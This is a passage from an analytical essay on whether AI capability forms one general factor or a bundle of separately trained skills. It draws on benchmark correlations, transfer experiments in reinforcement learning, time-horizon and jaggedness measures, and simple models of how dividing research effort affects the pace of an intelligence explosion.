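Most of the pattern survives in each case, so date or size alone can't fully explain it. Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance. In his preferred model, which includes size and allows scores to follow an S-shaped curve, the largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. When he kept the curve but left out size, they accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve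 seems to have split the general factor into several, and adding size made almost no further difference.

Adjusting for model size could also remove too much. If enlarging a network improves one mechanism behind all its skills, the general factor should rise with size, and subtracting the effect of size would subtract the central capability too. Zhu makes a similar point about release dates, since later models reflect real progress. Both views therefore predict that the correlations will fall after such an adjustment.

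The adjustments can also remove too little. A company may release a flagship model and a budget version in the same month, and the flagship usually gets more computing power and more careful training in every skill. Zhu also adjusted for training compute and found that this added little once the effect of release date was removed, but compute figures were available for only some of the models.

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes completely different work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. This is like a firm raising its budgets for translation, chess and route planning at the same time. Progress in the contingent world can stay broad as long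 as investment keeps growing, but developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark.

The amount developers spend on specialised training data is some evidence for the contingent world, and Epoch AI considers it stronger than the evidence from Claude. It isn't decisive, because data that developers buy for one industry might also improve their models in ten others.

### What would separate the explanations

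Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual follow the general dimension. If developers have raised each skill separately, a skill that nobody has worked on should lag behind. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure that a skill is unusual for it. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests they do well on, which makes lagging skills look more common than they are.

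Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by adapting three tests psychologists use on people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, which fits a general ability. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with those benchmarks.

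The models generally did worse with pictures than with text. On one version of the token search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a written description. People found the picture patterns much easier than the written ones. With so few models, the correlations are imprecise, but they show how a set of mostly written benchmarks could miss a serious weakness.

Another approach is to compare models that came out at the same time and used the same amount of computing power. If there is a central capability, a model that beats the others at programming should usually beat them at chemistry too. If developers are dividing a fixed budget among separate skills, strength in programming should come with some weakness in chemistry. A positive correlation would still be ambiguous, because a company with better engineers might improve every skill separately. Comparing models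 from a single company would reduce this problem, but few companies release enough models of the same size for a useful comparison.

The most direct way to test the four explanations is to change one model's training in a single skill and measure its other skills, because the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation for the general factor | What happens to other skills when developers train one |
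|---|---|
| Central capability | Nearly all improve, if the training reaches the shared mechanism |
| Overlapping modules | Each improves in proportion to the modules it shares with the trained skill |
| Mutualism | They improve later, as the model goes on learning |
| Separate work on every skill | They stay about the same |

The qualification in the first row matters because training in chemistry could teach a model the boiling points of a thousand compounds without improving its reasoning. Its programming ability would then stay the same even if a central capability existed. So finding no improvement in other skills counts against a central capability only if the training required the model to get better at solving problems, not just to remember more.

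## Whether training one skill improves others

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained small language models on one subject, often mathematics, and compared the models' scores on other subjects before and after. The results depend on what a model had already learned, and therefore on how developers built it.

### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a single run on a vast collection of text prepares a model for chemistry, law and French. A better algorithm or a larger network at this stage improves most skills, so most of the work developers do here benefits many skills at once. They still have to make some trade-offs between skills when they choose how much text of each kind to include.

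In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to good grades more likely. In mathematics, the scorer compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it runs the code against tests. Conversation has no right answer, so developers use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which they would prefer. Before RL, or instead of it, developers may also train a model to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

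Developers divide their effort in this later stage because each kind of task needs its own problems and often its own scorer. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a typical set of scorers: exact matching for questions with fixed answers, a sealed environment for running code, reward models for particular subjects, and a different kind of reward model for web search. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's rule", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. If RL improved only the tasks developers trained on, models would fall steadily further behind on work that is hard to check, but transfer between tasks could prevent this.

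### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning did consistently better in those subjects than models trained by imitation.

They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same set of mathematics problems. Imitation raised the average mathematics score from 27.7 to 49.8 per cent, and RL raised it to 53.8. The two methods differed much more on four tests of conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false statements. Imitation lowered the average score on these tests from 45.7 to 21.1 per cent, while RL raised it to 53.2.

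Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index, which is the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. On other reasoning tests, such as science, coding and planning, the RL copy scored 80. But a large gain on one test can inflate the index. Another imitation copy scored 742 even though it got worse at coding, because its result on a single planning test rose from 10.7 to 69.3 per cent.

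In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 48,000 problems from the same collection. Seven of their 18 tests show how differently the two models responded.

| Test | Qwen before and after (%) | Gemma before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Competition programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
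| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science questions | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

On five of these tests, training on the same mathematics problems raised one model's scores and lowered the other's, so the effect of mathematics training on planning depends on the model. Part of the reason may be that Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, whereas Qwen had only been pretrained.

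On the same planning test, Qwen's starting score was 54.3 per cent in the later study and 10.7 per cent in Huan and colleagues' study. Most of the 55-point gain that Huan and colleagues measured for RL was therefore probably due to how they ran or scored the test. Their positive result for RL doesn't depend on the planning gain, since science and coding improved too. The effect on following instructions is less clear, because it improved slightly in their experiment and fell by almost seven points in the later one.

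When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it improved at programming and scored 46.2 per cent instead of 33.1 on a hard school mathematics contest. It again got slightly worse at using software tools. Training by imitation did the most damage. It raised Qwen's score on that contest from 14 to 63 per cent but cut its score for spotting false statements from 36 per cent to zero, and it lowered all of Gemma's scores outside mathematics.

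### Transfer between four subjects

The clearest cases of little transfer come from *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained each copy of a smaller Qwen model (4 billion parameters) on 5,000 problems in either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems concern islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

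| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Almost any training seems to improve a model's mathematics, but only logic training improves its logic much. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned plenty of mathematics in pretraining, which any later training could bring out, but had learned little about logic puzzles.

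The gains in mathematics may not be real transfer, though. The untrained model scored about 40 per cent in this experiment and 60.6 after logic training, but another group measured the same untrained model at 71.6 per cent on the same test. In science, the untrained model in this experiment scored about 10 per cent on four-option questions, where guessing should give 25. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer and put it where the scorer looks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that scored only 13 per cent in mathematics, largely because it ignored the required answer format.

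Gains were similarly selective in other experiments. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a model on games improved its algebra by 21.8 per cent even though it remained poor at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles improved models' mathematics but often lowered their coding scores.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects, one after the other. A model that learned science and then mathematics scored 25.4 per cent in science, nearly 13 points below a model that had learned only science. A model that learned them in the opposite order scored 40.8 per cent in science. Mixing the subjects avoided most of the harm. A single model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4 per cent in mathematics, 40.0 in science and 95.4 in logic, while models trained on only one of the subjects scored 82.8, 38.3 and 88.1 respectively.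 So a model of this size could learn all three skills, and the interference came mainly from teaching them one after another.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Developers would most like skills to transfer from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where and What to Reward?* with the same small Qwen model. They gave each copy 5,000 prompts and varied only the subject and the scorer.

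The copy that trained on mathematics with an answer checker raised its score on short programming tasks from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, though it had seen almost no programming problems. A second copy, trained with a reward model on conversation, did about as well in both mathematics and programming. Better formatting explains little of the gain in mathematics, because formatting errors were rare from the start, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to about 20 per cent of answers.

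Training on mathematics improved conversation much less than training on conversation did. On one test, in which another AI model compares a model's replies with a rival's, the untrained model won 4.3 per cent of comparisons, the copy trained on mathematics won 29.9 per cent, and the one trained on conversation won 61.2 per cent. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable problems as the mathematics copy, across many subjects, won only 30.3 per cent.

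Transfer therefore ran in both directions, but it was much stronger from conversation to mathematics than the reverse. This weighs against the view that progress in mathematics and code will bring progress in everything else. It also weighs against the claim that developers can train only what they can check, since the reward model was never given a correct answer. However, conversation prompts cover many subjects, so training on them is closer to a broad education than to practice in a single skill. A reward model also predicts what people like, which may be a poor guide to whether a business plan will work.

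### New abilities or better choices

Yin and colleagues found that the first 1,000 RL prompts produced most of the gain on checkable tasks. Gains from so few prompts suggest that RL was partly making better use of abilities the model had already learned in pretraining.

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of how training one skill could improve others. A model first picks a strategy for a problem, such as simplifying an equation or trying every case, and then carries it out. RL makes the model more likely to pick strategies that earned rewards, both on the training problems and on problems that resemble them.

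Suppose that on a new problem a model would pick strategy A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Mathematics training rewards A and B equally and never rewards C. In the simplest version of the theory, the model eventually drops C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, so B's share rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent. The training has therefore helped if only B solves the new problem, but if only C does, the model can no longer solve it. The theory also explains why imitation is riskier than RL. Imitation rewards only the demonstrated strategy, while RL rewards any that works.

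Some of their evidence fits the view that RL helps a model choose better among strategies it already has. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On the 30 problems of one mathematics contest, its success rate on a single attempt rose from about 16 to 33 per cent. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 27 of them at least once and the trained model only 25. Lucky guesses may account for a few of these, since the answers are whole numbers below 1,000. On a planning task where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training increased the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. So even if RL only improves the choice among old strategies, it can evidently extend what a model can do in practice.

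None of the four explanations for a general factor predicts that training one skill will damage another. Apart from such damage, the results look most like overlapping modules, with large gains on closely related tasks and small ones elsewhere. They don't rule out a central capability that develops during pretraining, because all these experiments began after pretraining. The models were also small, and training one skill might improve others more in larger models.

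### Time horizons in different fields

Transfer that strong would tend to raise a model's skills together, and time horizons roughly measure how far apart those skills are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from Tesla's self-driving data. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

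With a doubling every four months, a 64-fold gap is a two-year delay. Computer use could therefore stay two years behind software indefinitely while improving just as fast. Part of its weakness was simply inaccurate mouse clicks, which caused 75 per cent of the failures examined on one of the benchmarks.

Self-driving improved more slowly, with its measure of reliability doubling about every 20 months. If both trends lasted five years, the software horizon would grow by a factor of about 33,000 and the self-driving measure by a factor of eight.

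Software horizons have since risen much further, but comparable figures for other fields are scarce. In November 2026, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still relied on the 2025 estimate for computer use. METR's benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to score, and barely test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

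Self-driving has improved slowly, which is evidence against a central capability that improves all skills at the same rate, though driving also involves sensors, safety rules and a physical car.

### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call a model "jagged" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs greatly from a human's. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on this. They first convert each of a model's scores to a human scale:

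z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A model's jaggedness profile is its set of z-scores. The jaggedness index is their standard deviation, so it is zero for a model that is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount at everything. Z-scores above 3 count as 3, and those below −3 count as −3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate the index.

Their worked example uses two tests, a 15-question mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Human entrants in the contest averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. The index is half the distance between these two standardized scores, or z-scores, which gives 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, with z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47,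 and its performance was also more even, with an index of 0.91.

That fall is partly an artefact of the mathematics test. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini had little room to move further ahead in mathematics while it caught up on puzzles. Capping z-scores at 3 similarly hides differences above that level, so a future model that was 4 standard deviations above people at negotiation and 400 above them at arithmetic would count as perfectly smooth.

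How jagged a model looks also depends on the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest using ten to twenty broad mental abilities, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the jobs people give to AI. European officials list about 14,000 occupational skills, and a model that looks smooth across ten categories might look very jagged across those.

### Will the unevenness last?

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things. One reason she gives is that tasks such as business strategy are hard to score. Another is that the context for some work is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but a colleague of Toner's who manages university grants has to use several clumsy websites, work around outdated instructions and know whom to call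 for an exception.

She also points to work in which opponents try to make the AI fail, as in war, and to physical work. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and tinkers with them until they work. A senior colleague could advise him by video call, but only after decades of doing such work himself. A model that chats well with one person may also be far from able to manage a group with conflicting interests over several years.

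The experiments directly support the first reason, though Yin and colleagues' reward model shows that training can extend to hard-to-check work. The point about context doesn't depend on how intelligence is built, because even a machine with a perfect central capability would lack information such as whom to call at Georgetown University. New employees also lack this information at first, but they usually learn it within weeks.

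Blogger Michael Dickens's essay *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from recent history. AI couldn't write working code until 2021 and could barely do arithmetic then. Five years later it was solving open problems in mathematics. Dickens argues that extrapolations should include skills AI doesn't yet have, and that expecting it to improve only at what it already does well is a strong prediction against the trend.

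Toner and Dickens agree on more than their titles suggest. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at nearly everything, and he doesn't claim to know in what order it will gain skills. If AI's computer use always stayed two years behind its software skills, AI would keep improving but remain uneven. They differ on how to plan. Toner thinks people working with AI may outperform AI alone for quite a long time. Dickens is skeptical of any multi-year project that gives AI the work it does well and leaves the rest to people. He wouldn't be surprised if robots were better than the best human electricians by 2029.

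The important question is therefore how long the weak skills lag. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) estimates a lag of about two years for tasks that are hard to check. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent by November. On another benchmark, which compares models' ratings of philosophical arguments with experts' ratings, he expects models to match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

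Todd makes a fair distinction between being worse at a task and improving slowly at it. His examples support Dickens's view for desk work, but they are all tasks that people have found a way to score or sell. Toner's case is stronger for work that people haven't found a way to score or sell, and for the physical world, where self-driving has improved much more slowly than software.

The record Dickens describes is also compatible with the bundle view, since it leaves open what each skill cost.

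### The cost of the next skill

Current AI systems look much like a shared base with separately trained additions. Pretraining supplies knowledge and strategies that many skills can use. RL then makes particular uses of these reliable, with some benefit to related skills and occasional harm to others. The line between base and additions isn't sharp, because broad RL on conversation also improved mathematics and code.

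Adding a skill can be cheap if pretraining has covered it and a computer can check the answers. Each of Yin and colleagues' training runs took about three hours on eight graphics chips, and the same few thousand mathematics problems also improved programming. Training on other subjects helped little with logic puzzles, but 5,000 example puzzles raised the score of Yang and colleagues' model from 21 to 98 per cent. Leading models cost far more to train, but a developer who already has one can add a skill without repeating its pretraining.

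The effort shifts to finding problems and building a scorer. A program can generate thousands of logic puzzles with their answers. Good training on open-ended tasks, however, needs a reward model, and in Yin and colleagues' experiments it kept benefiting from more prompts. A skill such as running a hospital may need real-world practice before anyone has a score to train on.

Interference between skills can further increase the compute needed to add a new one. Suppose a developer has added 50 skills to a pretrained model, using one unit of compute for each. Adding the next skill takes one unit if it doesn't harm the others, but 51 if the developer has to repeat the later training with all 51 skills mixed together. Developers can probably use less by mixing in only a sample of the old problems, but the compute needed for a new skill still depends partly on how many the model already has.

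## What dividing effort among skills does to the pace

If each new skill takes extra work, AI seems likely to progress more slowly the more skills it needs. A participant in the 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggested that AI must "progress slower if its success is driven by more distinct dedicated skills", and gave two reasons. If AI needs many different algorithms, they are less likely to turn out especially easy. And if its skills arrive at different times, a sudden jump in what it can do is harder to imagine.

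Both reasons are sensible, but neither is about the average pace, because AI could progress quickly without a lucky break or a sudden jump. Concluding that more skills mean slower progress also requires assumptions about how much work the skills take and how developers divide their effort. Simple calculations with invented numbers help separate these assumptions.

### The chance that every skill is easy

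If AI needs ten skills, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being easy, the chance that all ten are easy is 1 in 1,024. A single capability with the same odds would be easy half the time. The participant is right that when the list of skills is long, they are very unlikely to all be easy.

But it makes all-round bad luck just as unlikely, so the total time becomes more predictable without getting longer on average. Suppose a single capability is equally likely to be easy, taking a team one year, or hard, taking ten. The average is 5.5 years. If the same work is split into ten skills, each a tenth of the size, and the team does them one after another, the average is still 5.5 years, but about nine times out of ten the total is between 3.7 and 7.3 years.

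The result is very different if ten small teams work side by side and can't help one another. Each team has a tenth of the people and a tenth of the work, so it needs one year for an easy skill and ten for a hard one. The project finishes when the last team does, and because nobody can move to help a slow team, a single hard skill makes the whole project take ten years. The average is now almost ten years, although the amount of work is the same as before.

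The odds also depend on the skills being independent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one general method makes all ten skills easy, the chance of a lucky break in all of them is at least 10 per cent, about a hundred times as high as before. The success of large networks trained on text was arguably such a break, since it made translation, programming and school mathematics easier at the same time.

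An AI may not need every skill on the list either. If any eight of the ten are enough, the chance that enough of them are easy rises to about one in 18. MIRI expects a general AI to specialise in some fields and neglect others. It adds that Bostrom assumes a self-improving AI would normally learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because resources and infrastructure are useful for a wide range of goals. Specialising helps only if the AI can do without the hard skills. If one essential skill has a 5 per cent chance of being easy and all the others are certain to be easy, the chance for the whole set is 5 per cent, however many others there are.

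Growing effort doesn't change the odds, but it shortens the delays that bad luck causes. A team whose pace doubles every year finishes ten years' worth of work, measured at its starting pace, in about three years.

### Skills that arrive at different times

The participant's second reason was a reply to two ways Bostrom thinks AI might improve suddenly. A machine that reached human level could quickly read everything on the internet. Running it might also be a far more valuable use of computers than anything already running on them, so its owners would quickly give it many more. Both ideas make the most sense if a fully capable machine arrives all at once.

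Suppose instead that ten teams each work on a different skill. Each team has the same chance of a breakthrough every day, however long it has been trying, and needs five years on average. The first breakthrough comes after an average of 5/10 of a year. The next takes another 5/9 of a year on average, then 5/8, and so on, until one team is left and needs an average of five more years. All ten breakthroughs take an average of 14.6 years.

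In this example, the skills that make up AI arrive at different times. Five of the ten exist after about 3.2 years and nine after 9.6. Compared with a single capability that takes five years on average, six of the skills are expected sooner and four later, so people would see some of the effects of AI earlier and others much later.

The long wait for the last skill depends heavily on the assumptions. Every skill in the table still takes five years on average, except those in the third row.

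| Assumption | First skill expected (years) | Last skill expected (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed teams, with breakthroughs equally likely every day | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| Each skill arrives at a random time between years 4 and 6 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Teams that finish join those still working | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Each skill can also come from one breakthrough that serves all ten | 0.9 | 9.1 |

In the third row, researchers are equally productive on every skill, and doubling a team doubles its rate of breakthroughs. All the researchers are therefore always working on unfinished skills, and a new skill arrives every six months on average. Moving researchers between skills shortens the schedule by almost ten years without adding anyone to the project.

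The fourth row assumes that each skill would take its own team ten years on average, and that a shared breakthrough would also take ten years on average. The breakthrough delivers every skill the teams haven't yet achieved, which is five on average. This is the kind of sudden jump the participant found hard to imagine, so the argument against such jumps depends on skills arriving independently.

The reading group also discussed a simpler objection to Bostrom's example about the internet. An AI would probably have read most of it before reaching human level, since reading is useful early on. This was a good prediction, because developers trained language models on internet text when the models could still barely do arithmetic. A more capable successor therefore had much less to gain from reading. But the jump became less likely because developers used the material early, not because reading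 and arithmetic arrived through separate discoveries.

Larger budgets also shorten the gaps between skills. If the pace of research doubles every year, work that would take 14.6 years at the starting pace takes about 3.5. The skills still arrive one by one, but may come so close together that governments and companies have little time to respond to each.

### Multiplying the work or partitioning it

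So far, a team twice as large has worked twice as fast. Large research projects usually do worse than that, because people working in parallel try the same ideas or wait for one another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes this with a number λ (lambda). In its simplest form:

pace of progress = effort^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, developers need four times the effort to double the pace.

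If a project divides its effort equally among 16 skills, each of the 16 teams has a sixteenth of the effort. With λ at 0.5, each team works at a quarter of the pace of a project of the same total size that works on one central capability. If each skill needs as much work as the central capability would, the divided project takes four times as long. With n skills, it takes n^λ times as long.

But perhaps the 16 skills are parts of the same job, and each needs only a sixteenth of the work. Each team still works at a quarter of the pace, so it finishes its share in a quarter of the time. In general, the time is multiplied by n^(λ−1), which is below one whenever λ is below one. The next table gives both results for 16 skills.

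| λ | Time if each skill needs as much work as the central capability | Time if the skills share the same total work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times as long | The same |
| 0.75 | 8 times as long | One half |
| 0.5 | 4 times as long | One quarter |
| 0.25 | Twice as long | One eighth |

Dividing effort among skills therefore doesn't slow the work down in this model. It helps even when the total work is 16 times as large, because putting everyone on one skill at a time would take 16 times as long as building a central capability, instead of four times as long. Any slowdown comes entirely from the extra work. With 16 skills and λ at 0.5, the bundle is slower only if it needs more than four times as much total work as a central capability.

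Dividing effort probably helps less in practice, because a large project on a single capability also gives its teams different tasks, which already avoids some duplication. It is also hard to tell which row of the table is closest to reality because, as Tadepalli notes, λ can't be estimated separately from other unknowns using data on AI progress.

We can't tell which column applies from the number of skills on a list, because people can divide the same work as finely as they like. Splitting "programming" into designing and debugging doesn't double the work of building an AI programmer, and the 14,000 occupational skills that European officials list don't imply 14,000 projects of equal size. The participant's conclusion follows only if every additional skill adds work that developers would otherwise have avoided. This seems true of Mechanize's practice environments, since each corrects a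 single weakness, but it mostly isn't true of pretraining.

### When work on one skill helps the others

Real skills probably lie between these extremes. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, accepts that it does but adds that the skills have "substantial overlap". How much overlap would cancel the slowdown?

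In the earlier example, 16 skills each need as much work as a central capability, and λ is 0.5. If one team's progress on its own skill also improves each of the other 15 skills by a fifth as much, every skill gets its own team's progress plus 15 × 0.2 = 3 times as much from the others. Even this modest transfer makes the pace four times what it would be without the overlap, which exactly cancels the fourfold slowdown from dividing the effort.

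Yang and colleagues trained a small model on four subjects separately, and their results suggest how large the effect might be. On logic problems and puzzles, training on a different subject brought between 5 and 17 per cent of the gain that direct training did, and about 11 per cent on average. If that held among 16 skills, they would take about 1.5 times as long as a central capability instead of four times. The figure is rough because gains on a test aren't the same as progress towards a useful skill, and because transfer to mathematics in the same experiments was much larger.

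Interference between skills slows progress. If progress on each skill undoes 5 per cent as much progress on each of the others, the pace falls to a quarter and the 16 skills take 16 times as long. At about 7 per cent, progress stops. Such extreme results are unlikely because developers can avoid most interference by mixing subjects in training, but the timetable is still sensitive to small effects between skills.

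Those effects are hard to measure in leading models because, as a speaker in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* points out, outsiders don't know what the training contained.

### Hard skills and growing budgets

Equal division is also a poor plan if some skills are much harder than others. Suppose 15 of the 16 teams would finish in one year and the last would need four. If nobody moves, the project takes four years. If everyone joins the last team after the first year, the remaining skill gets 16 times as much effort. With λ at 0.5, the work goes four times as fast, so the remaining three years of work take nine months and the whole project takes 1.75 years. If the developers had known from the start which skill was hard, they could have given it just over half their effort and finished everything in 1.4 years.

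A linguist can't become a robotics engineer overnight, so human teams can't quickly shift their effort from one skill to another. Copies of an AI model could switch much faster, provided the model is competent at both kinds of research. AI labour might therefore reduce the slowdown from dividing effort among many skills, even if it were no better than human labour in any one field. Switching helps much less when progress on a skill depends on clinical trial results or data from real driving.

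If effort grows steadily, a slowdown of this kind becomes a fixed delay. When the pace of work on every skill doubles each year, a job four times as large takes at most two years longer, however large the original job was, because after two years the pace has quadrupled. With λ at 0.5, the pace doubles each year only if effort quadruples. The computing power behind leading AI systems grew about that fast for eight years after AlexNet, although computing power is only one part of research effort. A delay of 20 years at constant effort could therefore shrink to two years or less, which would be hard to notice in the history of AI.

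### What division does to the feedback

An intelligence explosion also depends on whether improvement speeds up. Under Bostrom's relation between effort and difficulty, it can speed up when the system itself supplies the effort. In the simplest case, dividing that effort among skills doesn't weaken the feedback enough to stall the process.

Tadepalli uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

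rate of progress = constant × effort^λ × level^(1−β)

"Level" means the current level of AI technology, and β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the level rises. AI supplies more of the effort as it becomes more efficient. If a 1 per cent rise in the level increases that effort by η (eta) per cent, growth accelerates when λ × η is greater than β.

Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.5, η is 1 and β is 0.25. Each doubling of the level then doubles the AI's research effort, which raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. New ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by 16 per cent. Growth is therefore 19 per cent faster after every doubling, so progress accelerates.

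If the system has to improve 16 identical skills in step, each gets a sixteenth of the effort and grows at a quarter of the rate it would with all the effort. Each doubling of the skills' level still makes growth 19 per cent faster. Dividing the effort slows growth by the same factor at every level, so the number of skills doesn't affect whether growth accelerates.

Dividing effort among skills can still delay an explosion greatly. Suppose that with a single capability, the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, then three, and so on, so that the formula goes to infinity after two years. With 16 skills, the doublings take 48 months, 24, 12 and so on, and the formula goes to infinity after eight years. In this example, dividing effort only postpones the explosion, though the six additional years would give people much more time to prepare. An observer who saw only one doubling in the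 first four years might reasonably conclude that the bundle view had ruled out an explosion.

Acceleration requires λ × η / β to be above one. Tadepalli estimates that it is about 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so recent data don't settle whether this condition holds. Dividing effort among identical skills wouldn't change the estimate. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, because the tasks that still need people can delay the rest.

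Buying more chips would shorten the delay. If outside investment doubled the pace every year, on top of the AI's own improvement, the two-year process would take about 1.3 years and the eight-year process about 2.7. Dividing effort among the 16 skills would then delay the project by less than a year and a half instead of six years.

### Choosing which skill to improve first

Skills also differ in how much they help with the next improvement. A discussion question in *Superintelligence 8* asks readers which ability they would build first if they could design new mental abilities but each took about a year. Suppose they want ten, and one of them makes building the others three times as fast. Building that one first takes four years in total, one for it and three for the other nine, while leaving it until last takes ten. Hanson's point that improving one of many modules does little for the whole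 applies to the immediate gain, but it doesn't account for how one module can speed up later work on the others.

A commenter on the guide gives another reason to begin with research. An AI that redesigns itself may have to relearn its skills each time, so it would be wasteful to learn all of them before the design is settled. Suppose the AI goes through five designs and needs ten skills in the end. Learning every skill with each design takes 50 rounds. If the AI learns only AI research with the first four designs, and all ten skills with the last, it needs 14 rounds.

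This makes a wide range of skills much less of an obstacle early in an explosion. But companies that sell AI might not follow the plan, because they need revenue from models that can do many jobs. The commenter also thinks that the other skills would take a while, partly because people share some information only with those they have come to trust, and that a rival project might take off in the meantime.

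As AI takes over more research tasks, the same chips have to be divided among all of them. Tadepalli calculates that if the chips can supply three times as much research labour as the human staff, automating more than 75 per cent of the tasks adds nothing to research output. Beyond that point, each task gets so little AI labour that people do better by returning to some of the tasks AI has already learned. Further progress needs more efficient AI or more chips.

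### If the number of skills keeps growing

If the number of skills grows as AI improves, that can change whether progress accelerates. In the earlier example, growth was 19 per cent faster after every doubling of the level. Suppose each doubling also doubles the number of skills that need separate work. Even if new skills start at the same level as the old ones, each team gets half its previous share of effort, which cuts its pace by 29 per cent. Growth is then 16 per cent slower after every doubling, and there is no explosion. To keep growth from slowing, the number of skills must rise by no more than about 41 per cent each time the level doubles.

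Human knowledge has grown somewhat like this. Another comment on *Superintelligence 8* calls Leonardo da Vinci the last universal genius, and notes that hundreds of new fields have developed since knowledge outgrew what one brain can hold. If AI needs a new set of specialised skills for each further advance, as human science often has, the bundle view could be a reason to expect no explosion at all, rather than a later one. But people divided knowledge into fields partly because nobody can learn them all. A single language model already draws on most fields, so the number of skills that need separate work may grow more slowly for AI than it did for people.

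## What happens when AI research needs every skill at once

Most of the calculations so far count progress on one skill even if the others don't improve, but research often needs all of them. A team that writes code a thousand times faster still can't finish a project until someone has decided which experiment to run and worked out what the result means.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job brings a limited gain, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then:

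speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

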